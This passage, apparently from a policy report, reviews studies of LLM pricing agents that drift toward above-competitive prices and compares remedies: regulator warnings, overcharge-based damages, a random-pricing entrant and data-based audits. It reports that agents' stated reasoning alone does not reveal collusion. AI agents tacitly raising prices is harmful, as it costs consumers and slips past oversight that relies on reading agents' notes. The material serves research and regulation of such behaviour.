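*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a milder warning with two other remedies. Garra first repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, running each set of instructions 21 times. P1 agents again charged more than P2 agents, but prices were not as close to the monopoly level as with GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76 percent of P1 runs and above the monopoly level in only about 5 percent. P2 agents charged slightly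 less than the competitive price on average.

Among the DeepSeek agents, a rival's last price also had about twice as much influence on P2 agents (a coefficient of 0.165) as on P1 agents (0.077), the reverse of the pattern with GPT-4. The P1 agents set higher prices but responded less to rivals, which fits poorly with the idea that punishment sustains the higher prices.

Garra then ran each remedy seven times with each set of instructions. In this table, the price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price:

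| Remedy | P1 price | P2 price | P1 price index | P1 runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| New entrant | 1.33 | 1.29 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

One remedy was a warning to the agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalize sustained high prices. It closed more than half the gap between P1 prices and the competitive price, but prices in nearly all the P1 runs stayed above the competitive level. The difference between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant under any of the three remedies. But with seven runs in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

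### Changing the payoffs or the market

For the damages remedy, Garra adapted a 2005 model of cartels by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines leave the long-run cartel price unchanged but damages that grow with the overcharge reduce it. Each period, the simulation deducted a penalty from the firm's profit:

penalty = probability of detection × accumulated overcharges

The overcharge is the amount by which a firm's price exceeds 1.47, times the units it sells. Older overcharges count for progressively less in the total. Detection becomes more likely when prices have been high over the past 25 periods or have just risen. Garra did not tell the agents about the penalty. They saw only lower profits, and their notes show no clear sign that they noticed a regulator.

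Even with higher damages, two firms could earn more by keeping prices moderately high than by competing. By Garra's formula, if both held a price of 1.65, each would keep about 27 per period after penalties, compared with 22.29 if they competed. At the monopoly price, each would keep only about 17. P1 agents still ended at a price of 1.51. The penalties began only in period 25, so an agent with a high price would have seen its profit drop suddenly, which may have led it to try lower prices.

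To use this remedy outside a simulation, a regulator would have to estimate the competitive and monopoly prices that the formula depends on. The remedy would also require a new law, because it makes firms pay for high prices they never agreed on.

Adding a third seller that picked a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period lowered prices the most. It reduced the competitive price for the two agents to about 1.39, and both P1 and P2 agents charged less than that. Garra warns that the result mixes the effect of ordinary competition with any disruption of the agents' coordination, and that prices below the competitive level are not necessarily a good target. The type of entrant also matters, since even five of Keppo and colleagues' language-model sellers kept prices above the competitive level. A seller that ignores its rivals seems to be more disruptive than another agent of the same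 kind, but a regulator cannot easily create such a seller.

### Inspecting the algorithm or its prices

Monitoring what the agents write would be cheaper, but Lee and Park (2026) studied nine language models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that reading agents' stated reasoning is not enough on its own to guard against collusion.

Harrington proposed a more fundamental change in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018). He argued that Section 1 does not cover collusion between programs that learn their pricing rules without human involvement. Cartel law concentrates on communication partly because courts cannot examine a strategy in a manager's head. Investigators can examine a program's strategy by reading the code, or by feeding the program different price histories and recording what it charges. Harrington therefore suggested prohibiting pricing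 algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms agreed on anything. To identify these properties, researchers would compare algorithms that reach high prices in simulations with those that compete, then check that a ban would not remove useful kinds of pricing.

A ban on certain kinds of pricing algorithm is harder to enforce against language models, because their code contains no readable pricing rule. An investigator would have to rely on tests of behavior, and a new model version or a few changed words in the instructions could make the results obsolete. If the ban covered punishing a rival's price cut, and judged punishment by the strength of the reaction, it would catch an ordinary competitor before it caught Fish and colleagues' P1 agents, which responded to price cuts only about a quarter as strongly as that competitor would.

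In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang avoid this difficulty with a test of pricing data that does not require the auditor to know why a seller chose its prices. For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates whether a different price would have earned more in the same periods, given what rivals were charging. The seller passes if it could have gained very little by switching. Members of a successful cartel fail because they have repeatedly forgone a profitable price cut.

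In the simulated market, if both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92, either could raise its profit for the period by about 22 percent by cutting its price to 1.66. If both charge 1.69, the average for GPT-4 agents with P2, the most profitable cut would raise profit by only about 5 percent. Moderate overpricing would therefore take more data to detect, and prices in the data must vary enough to show how buyers would have responded to a different price.

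Sellers that price badly, such as the GPT-5-mini agents that charged more than the monopoly price, also fail the test. Making the test a legal requirement would force firms to make profitable price cuts even when they expect rivals to respond. Courts now tolerate firms that independently hold back from such cuts.

### The case for waiting

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, who criticized the Q-learning experiments, argue that competition agencies need not yet be overly suspicious of self-learning algorithms. One of their points is that Q-learning needs a long training period, but this does not apply to language models.

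There are other reasons for patience. The evidence comes almost entirely from small simulated markets, and results vary widely between models. Several remedies pushed prices below the competitive level, so a badly chosen rule could also do harm. As the Third Circuit acknowledged, pricing software has legitimate uses too, such as responding quickly to changes in demand. A broad ban would put those uses at risk to prevent a harm that nobody has yet documented outside the laboratory.

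The lack of documented harm is only weakly reassuring, because two agents that raise prices independently leave no meeting or message for an investigator to find. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Better pricing could explain that faster growth without any collusion. Distinguishing better pricing from collusion would require detailed records of prices, sales and instructions. Glad observes that every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log, so agencies could require firms to keep these records now, before deciding whether to prohibit anything.
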